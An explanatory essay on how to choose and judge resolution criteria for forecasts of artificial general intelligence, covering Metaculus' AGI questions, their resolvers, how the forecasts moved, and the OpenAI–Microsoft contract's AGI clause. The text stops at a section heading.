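# How to Tell When Artificial General Intelligence Has Arrived: Criteria for Forecasting

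## What a forecast needs from a definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. That wording comes from *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The briefing also lists several alternatives. A 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security defined AGI as a system that could stand in for human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels, the lowest of which ChatGPT had already reached.

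The choice among such definitions can move a forecast by decades. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines able to do any task a human can do, and in 2116 for machines able to do any occupation. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap comes from the wording and how respondents interpreted it. More careful wording probably won't produce a single definition. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart sorted definitions of AGI into a taxonomy and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

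Anyone who forecasts AGI has to pick an observable event that will count as its arrival. That event is the trigger of the forecast.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question asks people for the probability of a future event and sets written rules for deciding later whether the event happened. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, hosts both binary questions, which ask for the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and date questions, which ask for a probability distribution over the dates when it could happen.

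A question's resolution criteria are its written rules, and its resolver is the person, committee or platform that decides whether events have satisfied them. On Metaculus, the platform's administrators normally resolve questions, but a few unusually important ones go to a Resolution Council, an individual or group named in advance in the criteria. A binary question can resolve as Yes or No, as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or as Annulled if the facts are clear but the question made no provision for them. Forecasters get no score for an Ambiguous or Annulled question. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract. If two diligent readers interpret them differently, they have forecast different events, and one of them will score badly through no fault of their own.

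A forecast needs a trigger because it can't be scored without a definite outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a scoring rule as a function that takes a prediction and an outcome and returns a number. One common rule, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. For the forecast "AGI arrives by 2030," two people could agree on every fact about what AI systems do on January 1, 2030, and still enter different values for o.

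Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* includes a quick check for ambiguous questions, the Clairvoyance Test, which the platform credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could settle it. A clairvoyant who saw every detail of 2030 would still have to ask what "AGI" meant. When a question fails, Metaculus advises breaking it into specific ones. For example, "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes questions about GDP rankings, reserve currencies and public debt. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term.

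Much simpler terms than "AGI" cause disputes too. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, people traded about $57 million in contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform", using two prediction markets (platforms where people buy and sell contracts on future events). She appeared in the background of the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics, without a microphone. Steptoe's *It's Not On The House* (2026), a law firm's account, describes how the two markets reached different results from the same broadcast. Polymarket ruled that she had performed. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, and the company, unsure whether she had sung, settled at the last traded price, 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes.

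### Why the vagueness hurts more now

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the problem with driving to the Bay Area. A vague destination causes more trouble the closer you get to it. A driver leaving Chicago can head west for days without choosing between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. Near the bay, the routes split and the driver needs to know which city to go to.

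An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, makes the same point using a holiday in New York. The travellers readily agree on the plane tickets, then argue about which Broadway theatre to visit and which seats to book. The post also treats disagreement over whether AGI has arrived as a sign that it is close. This inference is weak because people will disagree about an ill-defined target however far away it is. As one commenter objected, people also disagree heavily about the Second Coming, but nobody should conclude from this that it is near. The driving comparison relies only on the more modest claim that a vague destination causes more problems as you get closer to it.

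In 2026, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner offered a reason why the choice of definition has come to matter more. AI progress has been jagged, with systems strong in some areas and weak in others, so different definitions of AGI may be met at very different times. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a human, most definitions would have been met at about the same time and the choice among them would hardly have mattered. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks current systems are already inside it. Her evidence is that serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

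The same split appeared in reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quoted Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with language models, and the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. No test result would settle their disagreement, because they require different things of AGI.

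Some critics would give up on defining when AGI has arrived. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI marks no discontinuity in what AI systems are or in their effects on the world, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody a reason to act. This is a good argument against treating any single trigger as decisive, but a forecast doesn't need a decisive trigger. A trigger is useful if people can date it and check it, and if its occurrence would change what a reader should expect next. Toner similarly advises naming the particular milestone that would change things and explaining why it would.

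### Four kinds of trigger

The candidates differ in where one would look for the event.

- A capability shown in a test: an AI system reaches a stated score under stated conditions. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills, would be a trigger of this kind. So is the battery of tests in the Metaculus question on the first general AI system.
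- A use inside organisations: AI takes over work that people used to do. The AI newsletter thezvi includes in its list of events that people try to date the point at which AI has taken over AI research and development, with humans functionally out of the loop.
- An effect on the world: some quantity outside the AI industry moves. METR notes a proposal, from Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, to reserve the term for AI that brings 10% economic growth.
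- A declaration by someone: a person or body with standing announces that AGI is here, as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman came close to doing at Astra's launch.

These events have no fixed order. A system may pass a test years before any firm trusts it with the work, and firms may hand over the work long before the effect shows up in growth statistics. A declaration can come at any time. For this reason, *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends asking people whether they mean the date when something becomes feasible or the date when it happens. A test measures only the system, while its use and effects also depend on prices, laws, customers and habit.

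### Obscuring

Obscuring is any legal form or company practice that gives a false picture of whether a trigger has occurred. It can be concealment, which hides a trigger that has occurred, or overclaiming, which makes a trigger seem to have occurred when it has not. Both can work through law (statutory definitions, contracts, secrecy rules, the formal powers of an office) or through organisation (how a company divides work, keeps records, runs tests and decides what to release).

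Legal concealment can make a question resolve No even when the event happened. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it because it considered the specifics a matter of national intelligence. The market therefore resolved No. A question that requires a government agency to confirm an AI capability would run the same risk.

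A recent example of legal overclaiming is the executive order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which told US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) points out that, for the purposes of the order, the new word covers exactly what the old one covered in federal law: machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. A fairly simple program could meet that definition. The next day, California's governor ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term. If a forecaster's question had depended on official recognition of superintelligence, the answer would have differed between the federal government and California, even though no AI system had changed.

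A company could obscure how capable its AI is even if no law required it to. It could keep its strongest system for internal use and publish results only for a weaker one, or leave a manager's name on decisions that an AI system makes. It could also overstate what its AI can do by crediting it with projects that engineers had to rescue. An outsider who reads only the company's summary could not detect any of this.

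### Five tests for a trigger

The simplest test of a definition is whether outsiders can see the event it describes. They can easily see a public benchmark score, but mostly can't see the division of labour inside a laboratory. Delay also matters, especially when the forecast is for a date. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract on the end of a US government shutdown that was to pay out according to the website of the Office of Personnel Management. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't change until November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

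A definition is sharp if it draws a clear line. A score on ARC-AGI-3 is a sharp criterion only if the forecast question specifies the harness, the software that surrounds a model during the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter specific to its provider and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. A 90% threshold would therefore have been both met and missed on the same day, depending on the harness. A sharp line can also be in the wrong place. Parallel Forecast gives the example of asking when machines could do 100% of jobs. The answer may differ greatly from the answer for 99.999%, because the last fraction can be delayed by some odd occupation that nobody has bothered to automate.

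Tightly worded criteria can still miss what the asker cared about. Gil calls such questions misaligned and distinguishes them from ambiguous ones, whose criteria allow competing readings. The missile contract was misaligned. Where criteria are likely to miss in this way, he suggests that some deliberate looseness and a trusted resolver may work better than precision, though this relies heavily on the resolver's judgment.

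The resolver should therefore be independent, with nothing to gain from the answer. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* says the resolver should be the platform's administrators or an outside third party. It also warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, since public figures tend to become vague under pressure. This weakness is severe in declarations of AGI, because the speaker often sells the product. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had specified a definition, test or threshold when they made their claims in September. Gil, writing in 2021, did not think corrupt resolvers were a big problem in the markets of the day, because users would desert a crooked platform. The threat of losing users is a weaker check when the resolver is the one company that holds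 the evidence.

A definition is resistant if nobody can hide the event or fake it. Unlike visibility, resistance concerns deliberate attempts to mislead. In a market on territorial control in Ukraine, someone allegedly edited the online map that the contract named as its source, even though the map was highly visible. Gil connects such cases with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The temptation to manipulate the result grows with the stakes, which for AGI include contracts, regulation and company valuations.

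The last test is timing, meaning whether the trigger occurs before or after the change that people care about. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* faults one well-known definition, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, because the developments worth watching for will already have happened by then. Its example about "transformative AI", meaning AI that precipitates a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, shows that the right date can be ambiguous. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have taken ten years to bring about such a transition on its own, and the AI of 2026 would take one year. The 2026 systems then precipitate the change, although the 2025 systems were already capable of it. A government that wanted time to prepare would have needed the earlier date, while an economist dating the transition itself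 would want the later one.

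## The Metaculus question on the first general AI system

People who quote a crowd forecast of AGI are often quoting a single Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also known as question 5121. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, wrote it in August 2020, and about 1,900 people have since entered forecasts. It stays open until December 2199. To meet the question's criteria, a single AI system must be able to pass four tests.

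### What the system has to do

The criteria have changed at least once. An older version survives in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people trade with play money. In that version, a single piece of software has to be able to do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to expose the machine. Participants can send text, images and audio files.
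- Assemble a detailed model car by following instructions written for people. The example is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car of 1979. The system can use whatever robotic hardware suits the job, but it has to work autonomously.
- Score at least 90% on average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems. Only one answer per problem counts, and the program has to pass every test case.

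Each test is supposed to be one that at least some humans could complete, but they needn't be the same humans for every test, which makes the combined bar higher than it sounds. Very few people could score 90% on MMLU, whose subjects range from law to physics, and even fewer could also solve the programming problems.

By March 15, 2026, the date of the copy stored in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, Metaculus had dropped the 75% minimum for each subject and kept only the 90% average. It is unclear exactly when or why it did so. One good reason would be that errors in a single subject's answer key could disqualify a capable system. If the official answers were wrong for 30% of the questions in a subject, a system that always answered correctly would score about 70% there and fail. Under the newer wording, a system could score zero in one subject and still qualify by averaging about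 91.6% in the other 56. The change probably had little effect on forecasts, because MMLU was already the easiest of the four conditions, but forecasts made before and after it are, strictly, about different events.

### Where the four conditions stand

Language models reached the required MMLU average some time ago. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a harder exam because models were already scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU. A resolver would need only a published score and some assurance that the same system could meet the other three conditions. The score would be harder to interpret, because MMLU's questions and answers are public and the criteria don't forbid a developer from training on them.

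Even so, a high score alone doesn't settle a question. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), a separate question about MMLU, was still open in November 2025. Its median was January 5, 2026. Its lower quartile, the date by which forecasters saw a 25% chance of the event, was December 31, 2024, almost a year in the past.

The best coding systems of 2026 can probably meet the APPS threshold. Developers have largely moved on to harder tests, so a resolver may have to wait for someone to run this older one. It would be easy to run, since the problems are public and a computer can check the answers. The resolver has the most discretion in applying the rule about a single answer. The criteria distinguish this from generating several outputs and choosing the best, but a modern coding agent may write a draft, run it and fix the bugs before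 submitting anything. The resolver must decide whether the final program counts as a first answer or the best of several, because the 2020 wording doesn't specify.

The Turing test is much further from a clear result. Language models have fooled judges in short text chats, but a two-hour test with images, audio and judges who are trying to catch the machine is far harder. A commercial chatbot would also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon, and the chatbot would refuse in a way that no human participant would. Someone would therefore have to adapt a strong system to impersonate people, then recruit judges and human participants and publish the results. AI companies have no obvious commercial reason to do this.

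The transcripts, the judges' instructions and some information about who the judges were would all help a resolver decide whether a system had passed, but the criteria contain no pass mark. They require a system that can "reliably" pass, yet they accept a single demonstration. If a resolver set a numerical threshold for reliability, a system could pass one demonstration and still fall below it.

Suppose ten judges each talk to one machine and one human, and the system passes if fewer than seven of them pick out the machine. A perfect imitator, which judges could identify only by guessing, would fail 17% of the time. A weaker system that each judge had a 60% chance of identifying would pass 62% of the time. If its developer ran the test twice and published only the better run, its chance of passing would rise to 85%. Metaculus' administrators have to decide whether a test was well designed,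 and they could demand more judges or a record of every attempt. The criteria also let them accept a "sufficiently similar" test, so they would have to decide whether, say, a 90-minute conversation without audio was close enough.

The model car is probably the condition that will take longest, because it requires dexterity and robotic hardware as well as reasoning, where language models have improved quickly. A careful resolver would want uncut video, a witness from outside the company, and proof that nobody was steering the robot remotely. This condition's wording also gives the resolver the most freedom. The system has to assemble the model "satisfactorily", but the model can be an equivalent one and the demonstration a sufficiently similar one. A generous resolver might accept flat-pack furniture, while a strict one might insist on hundreds of small parts. Success would not necessarily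 show the "general robotic capabilities" that the condition states as its aim, since a robot that had rehearsed one kit for six months could build that kit without being able to do much else.

A single "unified" system must have all four abilities. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while building the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, but the criteria's examples don't exclude one very well. A company could put four specialist models behind one chat window and have a fifth write the explanations, and an outsider would struggle to tell. The requirement also doesn't rule out a single neural network trained on just these four tasks, which would be unified in the ordinary sense but could be poor at everything else.

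### Who decides

The question resolves as soon as one of three things happens: a system directly demonstrates all four abilities, the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it has them, or a committee of three decides by majority vote that the criteria are met. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith.

The developer route is the easiest to abuse because it requires no demonstration. The only safeguard is that the developer's statement must be "credible", and somebody has to judge that. A statement that a named system had scored 93% on APPS and built the model Ferrari would at least be specific enough to challenge. A general announcement of AGI, such as Greg Brockman's in September 2026, is much harder to check against the four conditions.

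The committee can correct for a dishonest developer or for a benchmark that nobody runs any more. But it is less independent than the administrators or outside third party that Metaculus' checklist recommends, because the question's author sits on it and picks the other two members. The three members could also reasonably disagree about what the wording leaves open, and two votes would decide the result. Forecasters therefore have to predict the members' judgment as well as the progress of AI.

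The question resolves to the first date on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the verdict comes later. If a committee ruled in 2029 that a system announced in 2027 had met the criteria, the answer would be 2027. But a system that a company kept for internal use would not count until someone described it in public.

### Why four conditions take longer than one

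Suppose that the chances of meeting the conditions by 2030 are 90% for MMLU, 80% for APPS, 70% for the Turing test and 50% for the model car. Someone who looked at these numbers quickly might conclude that AGI by 2030 was more likely than not. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them happen is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.252,

or about 25%. The chance can't exceed 50% however the outcomes are related, because the system can't meet all four conditions without building the car. It reaches 50% only if they are perfectly correlated, in the sense that any future with the robot also contains the other three abilities.

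The truth probably lies between these figures. Faster progress in AI would help with all four conditions, so meeting one should make the others somewhat more likely. One way to estimate the chance of meeting all four is to start with the hardest condition, then estimate how likely each of the others is if the harder ones are met. If the robot condition has a 50% chance of being met, and the Turing test, APPS and MMLU conditions then have chances of 90%, 95% and 98%, the chance of meeting all four is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 42%.

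The same reasoning applies to dates, because a system meets the full set only when it meets the last of the four conditions. If each condition had an even chance of being met by 2030, and they were independent, the chance of all four by then would be 1 in 16. For an even chance of all four, each would need a probability of about 84%. The "unified" clause pushes the date back further, because four companies could each meet one condition without any single system meeting them all.

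The three routes to resolution, by contrast, raise the probability, since any one of them is enough. If there is a 10% chance that a developer's statement or a committee vote resolves the question in the 75% of cases without a full demonstration, the total rises from 25% to 32.5%. A forecaster who expects a lenient resolver can reasonably give an earlier date than one who expects a strict resolver, even if they agree about the technology.

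### The "weakly general" question

Barnett's question has an easier predecessor, Metaculus question 3479, which Anthony (2020) opened in January 2020, seven months before Barnett's. It is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, but it originally had the bolder title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*.

The early text sets four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person was supposed to meet easily. The system has to pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. It has to score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. It has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from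 images of the pages. It also has to learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Like Barnett's question, this one has a "unified" clause. The question's author and two experts vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies, whereas in Barnett's question the committee is a separate route to resolution.

None of this looks very demanding compared with what AI systems were doing in 2026, yet the question was still open that October. This is partly because the criteria refer to a medal from the Loebner Prize, which last ran in 2019. A system can no longer win the medal, but the question can still resolve because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win it. A question that depended on the award itself, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, resolved as Ambiguous. The "of the type"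 wording, however, leaves a resolver to decide which other tests are similar enough to the rules of a defunct contest. Metaculus has tried to handle this part separately with *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had closed by December 2024 with a community forecast of 60% and was then still waiting to be resolved.

The SAT condition has a different problem. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, which was a sensible precaution against memorisation. But the developers of leading models train on enormous collections of text from the web, so a model could be excellent at school mathematics and still fail because its training data contained too many old exams. Outsiders would have no way of checking, since developers rarely publish the details of their training data and can keep them secret as ordinary commercial practice. Barnett's later question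 avoids this problem by setting no limit on training data, but that also removes the protection against memorisation.

The weak question also requires the system to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when Metaculus' median for the weak question was October 18, 2025. One trader bet against it, citing the game and the "unified system" requirement. The trader was right at least about Metaculus' question, which remained open long after that date. A developer can train a program to play one old video game, and a language model can answer the exam questions, but the criteria require one system to do both. A company gains little from demonstrating this. The weak question has probably stayed open as much because nobody has put together the demonstration as because the abilities are missing.

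### How the forecasts have moved

In early 2020, forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2050. This date follows from an undated article in The Decoder, which gave the median forecast as January 2026 and described it as about 25 years earlier than the first forecasts. The forecast on Barnett's question moved from about 2032 in August 2020 to about 2047 by October 2021.

The medians then fell sharply. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded them as of the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported them the following March, when the median date for the weak question was only a little over two years away. The table gives these and later medians from dated copies. A dash means the copy covers only the other question.

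| Date of copy | Weakly general AI (3479) | First general AI (5121) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| March 24, 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
| December 22, 2024 | – | January 1, 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 22, 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| August 9, 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
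| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

The date in the last row is very likely right. The weak question had 682 comments by then, compared with 617 in June, and the medians from late July are clearly different, so the earlier dates seem to belong to the autumn.

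Forecasters remained very uncertain even then. The middle half of the distribution for Barnett's question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For the weak question it ran from September 23, 2026, to November 1, 2029, so the lower quartile was a month in the past. A forecaster can consistently put probability on past dates because the question resolves to the date of the first public description, and a qualifying system may already exist that the resolver hasn't recognised yet. GPT-6 Astra had come out that September. Some of the probability on past dates may also come from people who forecast months earlier and never updated.

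### Capability or wording?

Changes in these medians don't necessarily track AI progress. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the median for Barnett's question moved almost three years later. If forecasters had been responding only to capability, this would mean that AI had progressed much more slowly than they expected. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI had advanced faster than predicted. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too.

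These findings can be reconciled, because Todd did not score forecasts about the model car task. Software could have improved faster than people expected while robotics lagged, and the question resolves only once every condition is met. But robotics can't explain the forecasts on the weak question, which doesn't require a robot. Its median was a little over two years away in March 2023, 21 months away in July 2025 and two years away in June 2026. For more than three years, the median date moved back about as fast as time passed, even though language models improved enormously. The most likely explanation is that forecasters gradually learned how hard the question would be to resolve, as the Loebner condition, the SAT clause and the Atari game remained unmet or unchecked.

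The forecast also depends on who is forecasting. The number of people who had forecast on Barnett's question rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 that August, while the median moved from 2030 to 2032. The tournament that Hadshar describes used a battery of tests very similar to Barnett's, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060, at a time when Metaculus' median for Barnett's question was 2040. The two groups differed by twenty years on nearly the same criteria, which is more than a plausible change to the wording would produce.

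The drop in autumn 2026 looks more like a response to improved capabilities. Between late July and late October, the median moved about 23 months earlier for Barnett's question and almost 12 months earlier for the weakly general AI question. In September, GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which requires some of the same quick learning as an Atari game. That is a good reason to expect weakly general AI sooner, but a weaker reason to expect a robot to build a model Ferrari sooner. Yet the median for Barnett's question moved further. Some forecasters may think that advances in reasoning will soon carry over to robotics. Others may expect a developer's statement to settle the question without any robot, or may be forecasting their own idea of AGI with little attention to the criteria.

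Forecasts of the individual conditions could distinguish these explanations, which the medians alone can't do. If the forecast for the robot had stayed at 2033 while the forecast for the whole battery moved to 2030, forecasters would have to be expecting a lenient resolver or ignoring the detailed requirements. The separate MMLU question already gives one such forecast. In November 2025 its median was about two months away, while the median for the whole battery was more than seven years away, so almost none of the expected wait came from MMLU.

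### Would such a system be able to do most jobs?

A common objection to Barnett's question is that a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most people's jobs. MMLU and APPS consist of short, self-contained problems, and the Turing test lasts two hours. Office workers have to remember what a client wanted last month, keep a project going for weeks and notice when the original plan has stopped making sense, and none of the conditions directly tests this. Assembling a kit with instructions is also very different from the work of a plumber, who has to work in a different building every day.

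Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a play-money market about this worry. It resolves Yes if its author finds it absurd to call the qualifying system AGI. The author's rough guide is whether the system has fundamental limits that would stop it from, for example, running a company or developing new medicines. The price was 76% in April 2026, but people had traded so little that it is very weak evidence.

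Defenders of the question can answer that the four tests are deliberately different from each other, so a system that could pass them all without special training for each could probably do many other things. This is plausible, but the criteria don't prohibit special training, so the argument holds only if developers don't train systems specifically to pass the tests.

A better reply concentrates on the Turing test. Competent judges would use the two hours for more than small talk. They could send the participants a contract with a mistake in it, teach them a new card game, or play them a recording of an argument and ask who was being unreasonable. A system that reliably passed such a test would match the human participants on almost any remote task that fits into two hours. That would be a very important development, whether or not we called it AGI. How much passing would show depends on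 the quality of the judges, so the administrators' discretion over the design of the test matters more than the exact MMLU threshold.

This reply still leaves out work that takes weeks and most manual work. Forecasters seem to expect large economic effects eventually. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the share of Americans in work five years after AGI was 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. But only 28 people had forecast, and five years gives later systems time to do what the first one couldn't. The forecast is therefore compatible with a first general AI system that could replace relatively few workers when it was announced.

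An AI system might also do most office work for years before any system passes all the tests. It might fail the Turing test because it answers too quickly, shows too much knowledge or refuses to pretend to be human, or it might pass that test but have no robot that can build the car. Someone who wants advance warning of changes in office work would do better to drop the Ferrari requirement and forecast the Turing test separately, with judges who set real work tasks.

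## Announcements by developers and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

A developer's statement is one of three ways to settle Barnett's question, and several other forecasting questions depend only on whether a company announces that it has built AGI. An announcement is easy to see and usually easy to date, because a press release or a post on X carries a timestamp. The question's author also doesn't have to define AGI, though the company may not define it either. The main weakness is that the company has an interest in the answer.

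That interest can lead a developer to stay silent about AGI as well as to boast of it. Until April 2026, Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI since 2019, would have lost valuable rights under the companies' contract once AGI arrived. The companies rewrote the terms several times, and each version changed what OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI.

### What counted as AGI under the contract

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) traced the clause through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights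 to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI.

The charter's definition is a poor basis for ending a licence. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the economic value of work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. AI can also change that value. If a system translated every document for almost nothing, translation would soon make up a tiny share of the economy, and the system's success would count for less toward "most economically valuable work".

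According to AI Productivity, a small trade site, the decision belonged to OpenAI's board. If so, the board could have freed the company from a major commercial obligation by declaring its own product AGI, under a definition loose enough to support several answers. The financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, joked in 2023 that OpenAI would one day hand its investors a cheque for their capped return and say goodbye, and that they would have no legal recourse. Microsoft, by contrast, would have wanted to deny that any system was AGI. The main restraint on OpenAI was probably that it still needed capital to pay for computing power, and an early declaration would have antagonised Microsoft, which supplied that capital.

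### The $100 billion threshold

A 2023 agreement between the companies apparently replaced this loose test with a financial one. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to those documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion.

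This protected Microsoft well, because OpenAI could no longer end the licence with a clever demonstration or a high test score. Its technology had to be capable of earning those investors their full return. This also meant that AGI would arrive much later under the contract, since a system could outperform people at most jobs for years before its profits approached $100 billion.

The threshold is less precise than it sounds because it depends on the "ability" to generate profits. Someone would have to forecast those profits, and checking past earnings couldn't settle a dispute over the forecast. For example, if OpenAI expected a system to earn $10 billion a year for ten years, it could argue that the system already qualified, while Microsoft could reply that competitors would cut the profits in half.

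Profit is also a poor measure of generality. An AI system that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a general system might earn little because its rivals were just as good. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave AI companies in the position of Uber and Lyft, which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

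### The expert panel

In October 2025, the companies agreed that a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would no longer be final and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

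A panel gave OpenAI less reason to overclaim, since a rejected declaration would have embarrassed the company without freeing it from anything. The 2030 limit also meant that OpenAI had less to gain from a declaration as time passed. A verified declaration in early 2026 could have ended Microsoft's rights to the research methods almost five years early, but one in late 2030 would have ended them only a few weeks early.

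For a forecaster, this was the best version of the clause because it combined a dated declaration with outside verification, and Microsoft had the means and a strong financial reason to contest a weak claim. But the process began only when OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel couldn't expose a system that the company wanted to keep quiet. The passages that Willison quotes also don't include the test the panel would have applied. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they didn't give the definition, so the panel might have been judging general intelligence or estimating profits.

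### The end of the clause

The panel has issued no known verdicts, and the companies amended the agreement again on April 27, 2026. *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) lists the new terms without using the term "AGI". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

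Willison took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder reported that it was gone. The contract isn't public, so this is an inference from an announcement. It is a strong inference, because the licence and the payments now have fixed end dates, which the companies could apply without knowing whether AGI had arrived.

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. On annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion, before any cap. If those payments previously stopped at AGI, as the new wording suggests, a declaration could have saved OpenAI billions of dollars a year, though since April 2026 it would save nothing.

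Traders had already noticed this incentive. A commenter on the Manifold market *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* worried that executives might hint at AGI just to escape the contract, and thought such a hint shouldn't count. Another trader expected no claim before OpenAI finished changing its corporate structure. Both forecasts depended at least as much on negotiations between companies as on technology.

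### Musk's lawsuit

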